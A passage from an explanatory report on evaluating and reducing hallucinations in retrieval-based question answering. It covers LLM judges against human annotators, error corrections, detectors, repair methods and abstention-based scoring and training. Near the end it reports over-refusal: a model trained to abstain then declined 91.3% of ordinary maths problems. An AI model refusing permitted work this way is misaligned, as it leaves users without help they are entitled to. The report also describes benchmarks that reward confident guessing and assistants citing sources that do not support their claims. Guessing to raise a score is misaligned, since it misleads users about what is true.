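| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, truth prompt | 20.7% | 22.3% | 12.7% |

Claude's rates are all within 2.4 points of the human ones, even though it disagreed with the annotator on 112 answers. Its false alarms and misses were about equally common, so they largely cancelled out in the rates. This doesn't help someone who needs to know which answers are false.

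Llama-3-8B reversed the human ranking. It ranked Mistral as the most truthful of the three generators because it missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers. Before the experiment, every judge, including Llama-3-8B, had passed six simple test cases, which included a correct answer with a true addition and a correct answer with a false one. Passing a few obvious examples is therefore poor evidence that a judge will mark real answers accurately.

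### How close the best judges come to people

With the truth prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the first annotator on 12.4% of the answers, GPT-5.4 on 13.7% and GPT-5-mini on 13.8%. The second human annotator disagreed with the first on 9.7% of the 300 answers that both marked. The best judges disagreed with the first annotator three or four percentage points more often than the second did, although the human and model rates come from different numbers of answers.

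Most of the gap came from long answers. The same three judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words. They disagreed on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, and on 20% to 23% of answers that were cut off at the length limit.

| Agreement with the first annotator (kappa) | Complete answers | Cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 0.83 | 0.75 |
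| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.80 | 0.53 |

On complete answers, the difference between these judges and the second person is well within the margin of error. The difference is larger on cut-off answers, though the ranges of uncertainty still overlap. A longer answer contains more claims, and one false claim fails it under the truth rule, so a judge has more chances to make a mistake. The subject matter may also contribute, since 192 of the 258 cut-off answers were replies to TruthfulQA questions, on which the two people also agreed least.

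The experiment covered only English questions with short references, and small models wrote all the answers. A stronger model would probably make fewer and subtler mistakes, which could be harder to catch. Every figure was calculated against one person's marks, which contain some errors. Newer models have replaced the best judges in the study, so the remaining gap may now be smaller. But a more capable judge can still apply the wrong definition, as GPT-5.4 did.

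### When the reference is wrong

A judge that follows either prompt will usually repeat an error in the reference. The support prompt requires it to treat the reference as true, and the truth prompt requires it to flag any answer whose main claim conflicts with the reference. A judge might detect a mistake, such as the death toll given for the Battle of Stones River, but neither prompt lets it report one. The experiment could not measure this problem because the human annotator followed the same rule.

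Using a language model to write the reference answers would save money, but the software would treat any mistakes in them as correct. Those mistakes would be especially hard to find if the generator had learned the same falsehood.

### When there is no reference

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 13 teams built software to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. The rules limited the models to 13 billion parameters and banned searching for evidence, so the results don't show how well the largest models can detect hallucinations.

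In the first task, the winning systems used only the question and the generated answer. Given a random hallucinated answer and a random sound one, the best system gave the hallucinated one the higher risk score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A different team won a separate test on answers from models that the software had not seen in training, with almost the same result.

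The first winner had scored 94% on the development set, the data that teams used to refine their systems. Its score fell to 77% on the final test partly because the material changed. The development set came from two collections, while the final test used only HalluScore, a set of questions selected because they had repeatedly made models hallucinate. A judge's accuracy on ordinary questions can therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the questions most likely to produce false answers.

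The second task comes closer to testing what a reference adds. Its questions came from the Arabic collection by Bekhouche and colleagues. In the "blind" version, the software decided without help whether an answer was hallucinated. In the "assisted" version, it was also given six possible answers, one of them correct. In both versions, it then had to pick the correct option. Detection counted for half the final score, and the share of cases in which both decisions were right counted for the other half.

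| Score out of 100 | Blind | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic knowledge, average of six teams | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Islamic knowledge, winning team | 85.9 | 88.2 |
| General knowledge, average of four teams | 68.5 | 78.8 |
| General knowledge, winning team | 83.5 | 85.7 |

The options helped on average, especially for weaker systems. In general knowledge, one team's score rose from 64.4 to 79.6, while the winner gained about two points. One team did slightly worse with the options. A trusted reference should help more, because a system given six options still has to work out which one is true. But the options may improve the score simply by showing which kinds of mistake are plausible. The experiment tested only software, so it can't confirm that a reference makes human annotators more accurate.

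An example from the competition shows why a judge needs to read the question as well as the reference. One question was what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. According to the reference, he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. A model answered "In the year 1945", and the annotators marked this as a hallucination. A program that only searched for the date would pass the answer because the year matches the reference, but in context the answer means that he graduated from Cairo University.

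### Where a judge can replace annotators

The evidence supports replacing most human votes when the answer is a single factual sentence, the reference is trustworthy and the judge is a leading model that applies the truth rule. Many GenQA answers are single factual sentences. On answers of this length, the best judges in Valjakka and colleagues' experiment agreed with the annotator about 95% of the time.

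People still have to mark a sample, because a judge's error rate depends on whose answers it is marking. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat a judge's marks as correct or apply rough corrections, such as combining the results of several prompts. The paper instead builds the judge's measured error rates into the estimate. A simple version uses the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of sound answers that it flags.

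corrected hallucination rate = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction can make an estimate worse if the error rates were measured on another system's answers. Suppose a developer had measured GPT-5.4, with the truth prompt, only on the answers of Llama and Gemma, where it flagged 87.9% of the hallucinated answers and 10.2% of the sound ones. It flagged 58.7% of Mistral's answers, so the formula would give a corrected rate of 0.484 / 0.777, or 62.4%. That is further from the annotator's figure of 51.0% than the uncorrected rate was. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 27.2% of Mistral's sound answers, far more than the 10.2% for the other two models. The human-marked sample therefore has to come from the system under test, and a developer should draw a new one when the system changes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* offers a version of its method that lets the error rates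 differ between groups of answers.

Such a sample is affordable. Muller and colleagues paid $0.30 per answer for three votes. At that rate, marking 300 answers would cost $90, compared with $6,000 for all 20,000. Checking added details against outside sources would increase the cost.

People also need to write and check the references, because a judge will apply a bad reference to every system it marks. They should mark a larger share of long answers, where the best judges disagreed with the annotator about one time in five. They should also look up details that matter to the user but are missing from the reference.

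Automatic marking calls for the most caution in expert subjects. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models from 2025 on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, while the examiners expected more than 90%. Another language model then graded the exam answers, and its marks differed substantially from those of the examining committee, which included experienced members of the chamber. Legal reasoning is harder to mark than a date of birth because two sound arguments can be worded and organised differently.

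## What risk remains when errors are caught only in evaluation?

When annotators reject the sentence that dates Gregory of Tours's birth to 1535, the system's accuracy score falls but the generator stays the same. The next person who asks will probably get the same wrong date. Finding errors in evaluation protects users only if someone responds by fixing the system, choosing a different one or deciding not to release it.

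A developer can't run the same check on live answers, because the check needs a reference answer that existed before the user asked. If the developer already had a trusted answer to the question, the system could return that and skip the generator.

The test also leaves out questions that the passage didn't settle, because they have no reference answer. These are among the questions most likely to cause errors, and users will still ask things that Wikipedia can't answer. Muller and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design their system for unanswerable questions, and suggest adding a way to decline them in future work. Their accuracy figures don't measure how the current system responds to such questions.

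### The case for measuring first

Muller and colleagues built a research prototype, so it is reasonable to measure its errors before trying to prevent them. Without a reliable error rate, nobody can tell whether a later fix has worked.

Muller and colleagues' Bengali results show how marking a system's answers can prevent harm. In Russian, the cross-lingual generator, which reads candidates in five languages, reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for the multilingual one. A developer who tested only Russian might have released the cross-lingual generator everywhere. In Bengali, however, its accuracy was at best 25.3%, while the multilingual generator reached 76.5%. Muller and colleagues suspect that poor translation of the Bengali questions led to poor candidates. The Bengali test had only 89 references, but a 51-point gap is far too large to be chance.

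### From flagged answers to false answers

The share of answers that annotators flag isn't the share that are false. Suppose annotators flag 20% of a system's answers, and that a separate check shows they catch 85% of false answers and pass 95% of true ones. If h is the true error rate, the flagged answers consist of 85% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones:

0.20 = 0.85h + 0.05(1 − h)

h = (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.80 = 18.75%

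This is the same correction as for an LLM judge, but it uses the share of true answers passed instead of the false-positive rate. On 10,000 questions of the same kind, the system would give 1,875 false answers. Annotators would catch about 1,594 of them, miss 281 and wrongly flag 406 true answers. Users would receive all 1,875 false answers because they have no annotators to check them.

The result depends heavily on how often annotators pass true answers. If they passed only 90% of them, the same 20% flag rate would imply an error rate of 13.3%. If they passed 80%, every flag could be a false alarm and the estimate would be zero. Muller and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators but not these two rates, so nobody can apply the correction to their results.

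Chance adds more uncertainty. GEN-TyDiQA has 593 English references. With that many test questions, the 95% margin on a flagged share of 20% is about 3.2 points. Dividing by 0.80 gives a margin of 4.0 points on the corrected rate, so the system might give between about 1,470 and 2,280 false answers per 10,000. With 89 questions, as in Bengali, the range would be roughly 840 to 2,910. Both ranges assume that the 85% and 95% are exact, which they wouldn't be in practice.

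Tests of public chatbots are often this small. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, reviewers checked 108 answers about heart failure from each of four chatbots against a 2022 clinical guideline and other medical evidence. They found hallucinations in six of DeepSeek's answers (5.6%) and 16 of Perplexity's (14.8%). The 95% intervals, 2.6% to 11.6% and 9.3% to 22.7%, overlap. Because all four chatbots answered the same questions, the researchers could also compare them question by question. This comparison showed a difference among the four, but no clear difference between DeepSeek and ChatGPT, which had eight hallucinated answers.

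### Errors that never appear in the sample

Some errors, such as a wrong drug dose, are rare but serious, and a test may include none of them. If a type of error occurs in a share r of all answers, the probability that n independent answers include no example is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on r of about 3/n when a test finds no such error.

For 593 answers with no such error, the limit is about 0.5%, so the system could still make this error about 50 times in 10,000 answers. If annotators catch only 85% of false answers, the limit rises to about 0.6%, because they might have missed an example. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 answers without this error, more than Muller and colleagues marked in all their evaluations together.

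### When users ask different questions

All these calculations assume that users ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test set. GEN-TyDiQA covers scientific and cultural questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. People also ask about this morning's news, their own medical symptoms and shop opening hours.

The mix of questions can greatly affect the measured error rate. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested four AI assistants on 30 core news questions. Leaving aside faults in sourcing, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. If 80% of the questions in a test resembled the first and 20% the second, the error rate would be 0.8 × 9% + 0.2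 × 48%, or about 17%. If users asked them in the opposite proportions, the same assistants would have an error rate of about 40%.

The mix of questions can also change which system looks better. On the ordinary English questions, Muller and colleagues' English-only generator beat the cross-lingual one by 43.6% to 31.0%. They then translated 116 questions about Japanese culture into English, and on these the cross-lingual generator won by 63.8% to 57.8%, presumably because Japanese pages had more of the answers. With only 116 questions, the second gap may be due to chance, but the English-only generator's large lead had clearly gone.

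A developer can reduce this problem by sampling real users' questions, writing reference answers for them, and repeating the test as the questions change. The test still measures only how often the system makes errors, so it can't warn a user that a particular answer is wrong.

### Limiting the sources

Several safeguards change what goes into the generator or what happens to its answers, without changing the generator itself. Muller and colleagues, for example, restricted retrieval to Wikipedia. Similarly, the European media project ChatEurope has a news chatbot that draws its answers only from vetted news articles.

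Giving a model trusted text can greatly reduce hallucinations. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model checked the same 213 prescriptions twice, once unaided and once with text from the drugs' package inserts. Reviewers found hallucinations, including wrong doses and invented drug interactions, in 42 of the unaided reviews (19.7%) and 10 of the reviews with inserts (4.7%). Eight of those ten concerned interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs, where the model had to combine several inserts. The study compares trusted text with no added text, so it doesn't measure the benefit of excluding bad sources from a system that already retrieves documents.

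Limiting the sources would not have prevented the Gregory error, because the sentence about the pope came from Wikipedia and was true. It removes some false candidates, but the generator can still produce wrong answers from good ones. Limiting the sources also reduces the number of questions the system can answer, and a system that cannot decline to answer may guess instead.

### Showing citations

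A citation gives the user something to check the answer against, much as a source passage does for an annotator. It helps only if the link leads to the right text and the user reads it.

The first condition often failed in the EBU and BBC test, in which 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems. Some gave no source, and others cited a page that didn't support the claim. In one case, Gemini took a joke about Elon Musk from a satirical Radio France programme and presented it as fact. It linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information.

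The second condition fails more often. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Even if a quarter of users checked every answer and every check exposed the error, about 1,400 of the 1,875 false answers in the earlier example would still get through. The real number would be higher, since few people who sometimes click will do so every time.

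Even professionals whose job includes checking can let errors pass. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot in which an AI tool drafted patient summaries for 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited the AI drafts less than physician-written summaries, even though senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. The pilot tested drafting rather than citations, but a reader who trusts a polished text has little reason to open its sources.

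### Withholding answers that look risky

A detector estimates how likely each answer is to be false or unsupported, and the system withholds the riskiest answers. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that uses three signals from inside the generator: the probability of each token it chose, how widely it spread probability over the alternatives, and its internal activations. A small network turns these into a risk score. The detector adds about a tenth of a second per 100 answers, which is fast enough for a live system.

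Reference answers can also help train a hallucination detector, a use Muller and colleagues didn't describe. For HaluNet, an LLM judge compared thousands of generated answers with references and labelled each one as supported or not. The detector learned which internal signals accompany unsupported answers, so it can score answers to questions that have no reference. Labels made in evaluation can therefore protect users indirectly, if the patterns carry over to new questions.

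Protecting users from wrong answers means losing some correct ones. The table applies the published results for one model, Llama-3-8B, to 10,000 questions about supplied passages. Without a detector, 17.1% of the model's answers were wrong, according to the judge.

| Policy | Answers shown | False answers shown | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 10,000 | 1,710 | 0 |
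| Withhold the riskiest fifth | 8,000 | 730 | 1,020 |
| Withhold the riskiest half | 5,000 | 175 | 3,465 |

Withholding half the answers cuts the error rate among the answers shown from 17.1% to 3.5%, but about 69% of the withheld answers were correct. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the answers are used for. A person asking about a drug dose may prefer no answer to a doubtful one, while someone checking a piece of trivia would probably rather see the doubtful answer.

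The counts come from labels by an LLM judge, which in this study was the same model that wrote the answers. Tong and colleagues also checked the detector against human labels on 300 answers, and 96.5% of the answers in the fifth it rated riskiest were wrong. Nearly half of the 300 answers were wrong, so a high figure was easier to reach than it would be with a generator that made fewer errors.

A detector can also check a response against the retrieved text and flag unsupported claims. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained one on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, summaries and descriptions in which people have marked the unsupported parts. It flagged 916 of 2,700 test responses. Of these, 740 contained unsupported content and 176 did not. It missed another 203 responses with unsupported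 content. Withholding every flagged response would have cut the share with unsupported content from 34.9% of all responses to 11.4% of those remaining. These results are from the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable output.

### Repairing answers afterwards

A system can try to correct a flagged response instead of withholding it. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on the 916 flagged responses. Their software split the responses into 7,926 single claims, and a language model estimated the probability that the source supported each one. For claims below 50%, the researchers compared three repair methods: deleting the claim, replacing it with a sentence from the source, and having a model rewrite it. The last two methods deleted the claim if the new text failed a further check.

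One claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible 15-year sentence but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the supported one: "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacing a claim could go badly wrong, as when the software replaced one about a restaurant's ambiance with a complaint about its menu.

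Three language models then judged whether each repaired response still contained unsupported content.

| Repair | Claims kept | Still faulty, judged by Qwen | Judged by Llama | Judged by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

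All three judges ranked the methods in the same order: deletion removed the most unsupported content and rewriting removed the least. They disagreed widely about the size of the improvement, with estimates for deletion ranging from 4 to 39 points. Their marks also matched the human annotations poorly, so the ranking is better evidence than any single percentage. The share of claims kept matters too, because an empty response would get a perfect score on this test.

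The software also edited about 147 of the 1,757 responses that the human annotators had marked as clean, or 8%. The detector had wrongly flagged 176 of these clean responses, and the software edited 83.5% of those. The other 1,581 never reached the repair stage.

Mulakkayala and colleagues can't tell whether those edits helped. Before any repair, the three judges found unsupported content in 74% to 98% of the 176 responses. The edits may have removed real errors that the annotators missed, or they may have damaged sound text because the judges and the claim checker were too strict. Of the flagged claims that the researchers could match to the annotations, about 60% contained nothing the annotators had marked. This suggests the checker was too strict, but the figure relies on the same annotations that are in doubt. Nobody rated the repaired text for usefulness, completeness or fluency, so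 the study doesn't show which version a reader would prefer.

Repair helps less with the one-sentence answers that GenQA systems typically give. If the checker rejected the claim that Gregory of Tours was born in 1535, deleting the claim would have the same effect as withholding the answer. Replacing it might return the sentence about the pope. Like any check against the retrieved text, this one would also miss errors copied from a bad source.

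### How often deployed systems err

Published error rates for products in use range from a few percent to nearly half, largely because the tests count different things. The largest test of news answers is still the EBU and BBC's, in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries marked 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint about Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patient records, at a group of seven hospitals.

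| Products tested | What counted as an error | Unit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four news assistants (EBU and BBC) | Any significant problem, including sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact | Answer | 45% |
| The same assistants | Significant inaccuracy, including altered quotations | Answer | 20% |
| Four chatbots on heart failure | Hallucination, checked against a guideline and medical evidence | Answer | 5.6% to 14.8% |
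| Hospital summary tool (Yesil Science) | Fact that an automated detector flagged as hallucinated | Single fact | 11.8% |

The 20% figure is closer to factual incorrectness, as the term is used in this field, than the 45% that is most often repeated. Much of the rest came from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for the other two assistants. These sourcing figures matter more to readers who want to trace an answer to a newspaper than to readers who want to know whether it is true.

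The news figures are also old. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 from free versions of the assistants, and every company has since replaced its models. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing. Yet the EBU was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports. According to the same article, 10% of people use chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. If error rates have halved in that time, the total number of false answers may have fallen by less than half, because more people are asking.

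Newer tests are more favourable but narrower. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots debunked most of the stories and outperformed the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A chatbot that debunks well-known propaganda may still get an obscure date wrong.

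The hospital rate of 11.8% is the share of individual facts that the detector flagged across 671 summaries containing 40,452 facts. An average summary had about 60 facts, of which about seven were flagged, so the percentage of summaries with at least one error would be far higher. The researchers had checked the detector against physicians on only five summaries, where the two agreed on 97% of 295 facts. The true rate would be nearer 9% if the remaining 3% were all false alarms, or nearer 15% if they were all misses, but five summaries are too few to rule out a larger error.

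According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from experimental clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47%. They judged 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. If hallucinations occurred independently at that rate, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one. Errors tend to cluster, so the actual share of affected notes is probably lower.

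The definition of hallucination can affect the reported rate as much as the unit of measurement does. TechTarget describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital doctors received summaries drafted by a system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The medical reference service epocrates reports rates of 25% for missing information, 20% for factual mistakes and 2% for made-up content. An evaluator who counted only made-up content as hallucination would report a rate of 2%, a tenth of the rate for factual mistakes.

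Reference answers can also help after a product's release. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff wrote benchmark answers to 22 questions and marked the chatbots' repeated responses by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated rules as current, and others applied a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. Some chatbots also changed their answers from one day to the next, which a single round of marking can miss.

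## Which changes to the model reduce false answers, and at what cost?

Developers can make false answers less likely by choosing a different model, changing how it picks words, or retraining it. Withholding or repairing a false answer leaves the model just as likely to write another. In recent tests, the biggest reductions came from getting models to decline more questions, which often meant losing some correct answers too.

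### The base model and its settings

Hsu and colleagues tried two pretrained models, BART and a version of T5, as generators. In early tests, BART tended to copy whole candidate sentences, while T5 combined parts of several candidates and hallucinated more. They report that tuning T5's settings largely removed the hallucinations, but they don't give rates before or after, or name the settings that helped. Tuning did not reduce BART's copying. On Amazon's internal questions, both models improved on sentence selection by about 20%, so the difference in style had little effect on overall accuracy.

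Those results date from 2021. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes on the CRAG test set. With retrieved text, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters answered 45.4% of the questions incorrectly, and one with 32 billion answered 27.1% incorrectly. The larger model needs roughly ten times as much computation per token.

A model can also make fewer errors without answering more questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 answered almost the same share of CRAG questions correctly (66.3% and 67.0%), but o3 was wrong on 33.1% and GPT-5 on 24.7%. Abstention accounts for almost all of this difference, since GPT-5 declined 8.3% of the questions and o3 only 0.6%.

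### Changing how the generator picks words

Context-aware decoding makes the generator rely more on the retrieved text and less on memory. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the retrieved text and once without it. The method then combines the two scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the text − α × score without the text

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and a larger α gives the text more influence. Suppose a retrieved page correctly names India as the most populous country, but the model learned "China" in training. The model gives "China" a probability of 0.90 and "India" 0.10 without the page, and 0.55 and 0.45 with it. If α is 1, the formula squares each answer's probability with the page and divides the result by its probability without the page. This gives 0.34 for "China" and 2.03 for "India", or 14% and 86% after rescaling.

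Context-aware decoding roughly doubles the computation, because the model has to score each token twice. It also favors the retrieved text even when that text is misleading. The model assigns the date 1535 a far higher probability with the sentence about Pope Gregory XIV than without it, so the method would make the false answer about Gregory of Tours more likely.

Another approach checks possible continuations while the generator is writing. Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2023), in *Think While You Write*, developed a method called TWEAK for turning lists of facts into sentences. At each step, the generator drafts the rest of the sentence for each candidate token. A second model, the verifier, then estimates how well the facts support the text so far and the drafted continuation:

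score = log-probability of the text so far + α × support

support = w × support for the text so far + (1 − w) × support for the continuation

The weight w grows as the sentence gets longer, so the continuation counts most at the start, when there is little text to check. The verifier tests only whether the text is faithful to the list, so it should reject the true statement "Dublin is Ireland's national capital" if the list includes only the fact that Dublin is Ireland's largest city.

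With a verifier trained for the task, TWEAK raised an automatic faithfulness score by an average of 2.24 points over beam search, which scored about 30. BERTScore, used here to measure quality, fell by only 0.14 points. The results were less favourable on unfamiliar material. With a general entailment model as the verifier, one generator's faithfulness score rose from 14.67 to 29.57, but its BLEU score fell from 37.25 to 11.53. BLEU is a poor guide to correctness, but a drop this large means the wording had moved far from the references.

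Generating the drafts also takes a lot of computation. If TWEAK checked only four candidates at each step of a 20-token answer, the generator would write 760 extra tokens, compared with 80 in total for a beam search of the same width. In a GenQA system, though, this kind of check might catch the Gregory error, because a good verifier would detect that the sentence about the pope doesn't support a claim about Gregory of Tours.

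A simpler method compares two complete answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and could be off by a point because of rounding.

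| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For every 100 questions, the check removed 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and 7 of its correct ones. It requires three calls to the model instead of one. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested. The questions also came without retrieved text. In a GenQA system, two attempts based on the same misleading sentence would often contain the same mistake, so the check would probably catch a smaller share of errors.

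### Confidence labels

A generator can also learn to write a confidence label before its answer. Gabburo and colleagues trained one without human-written answers. For each question, the generator received the sentence ranker's second to sixth choices and learned to produce its first choice. The researchers divided the ranker's scores into five equal bands, labelled "yes", "probably", "maybe", "doubt" and "no". They put the matching label before each candidate and before the target answer.

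The labels improved accuracy somewhat. On MS MARCO, it was 79.9% without labels, 82.0% with labels on the candidates and 82.5% with labels on the answers. The labels also gave some warning of errors. On WikiQA, 78.6% of the answers that the generator labelled "yes" were correct, compared with 71.2% for "probably", 69.1% for "maybe", 66.0% for "doubt" and 60.5% for "no".

The test set has only a few hundred questions, so the small differences between neighbouring labels may be due to chance. Even among answers labelled "no", three in five were correct, so a system that withheld every answer with that label would lose three correct answers for every two errors it stopped. The generator also learned its labels from the ranker's scores, which can be wrong. Answers with high-confidence labels copied more from the top candidate, so the false date for Gregory of Tours might well have had a high-confidence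 label.

Confidence is still an imperfect guide to accuracy in later models. Wei and colleagues grouped Llama-3.1-8B's answers by the model's confidence and found many wrong answers at every level, including the highest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of Kalai and colleagues' paper, reprints results from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, in which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning but less well afterwards.

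### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Abstention matters because training data can't cover every fact. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the errors of a model that has only learned to predict text, even if that text contains no mistakes. They treat the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The rate at which the model generates false statements is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements.

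For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the lowest error rate a model can reach is roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

A finished system can avoid hallucinating despite the limit. Retrieval can supply a missing birthday, and further training can teach the model to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the extreme example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would seldom be useful.

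Most tests discourage abstention because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed work this way. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

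Ranking models by accuracy alone can make a less reliable model look better. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. The ranking puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. A correct answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is:

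c × 1 − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, or c − ct > t − ct, which simplifies to c > t. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right, c, is above the threshold, t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
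| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the formula and the published version give 3.) With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. The rule helps only as far as the model can estimate its own chance of being right, because an overconfident model will still answer too often.

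### Turning marks into a reward

The marks from an evaluation can also be used to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and a marker scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Wei and colleagues used an LLM judge as the marker and gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule above with a threshold of 0.5.

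The strength of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If every response except a correct answer earned −1, the two would have the same reward, and training would favor neither. If abstaining earns 0 instead, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the two responses are a correct answer and an abstention, their rewards are 1 and 0, and the abstention has an advantage of −1. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions the model keeps getting wrong and discourages it on those the model can answer.

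Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG in several ways. The table shows its results on the test questions when it received retrieved text.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Imitating them, but with "I don't know" for questions the model couldn't answer | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
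| Reward for correct answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Training on the reference answers alone made hallucination worse, probably because it taught the model to answer even when it lacked the facts. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most correct answers but nearly eliminated abstention. Compared with that reward, the three-level reward halved the errors and lowered correct answers by 3.7 points, though it still produced more correct answers than the untrained model.

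The method in the third row required the researchers to draw 256 answers to every training question. They counted a question as one the model couldn't answer if none of the 256 was correct. After training, the model also declined questions in an unrelated subject. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it declined 91.3% of the questions and solved only 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with the three-level reward solved 84.6%.

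That reward has a bigger downside when the model has less to work with. Without retrieved text, a Qwen model's average share of wrong answers over four test sets fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the Llama model declined to answer 69.1% of questions even with retrieved text. Most of those refusals were probably sensible, since it had answered only 12.5% correctly before training.

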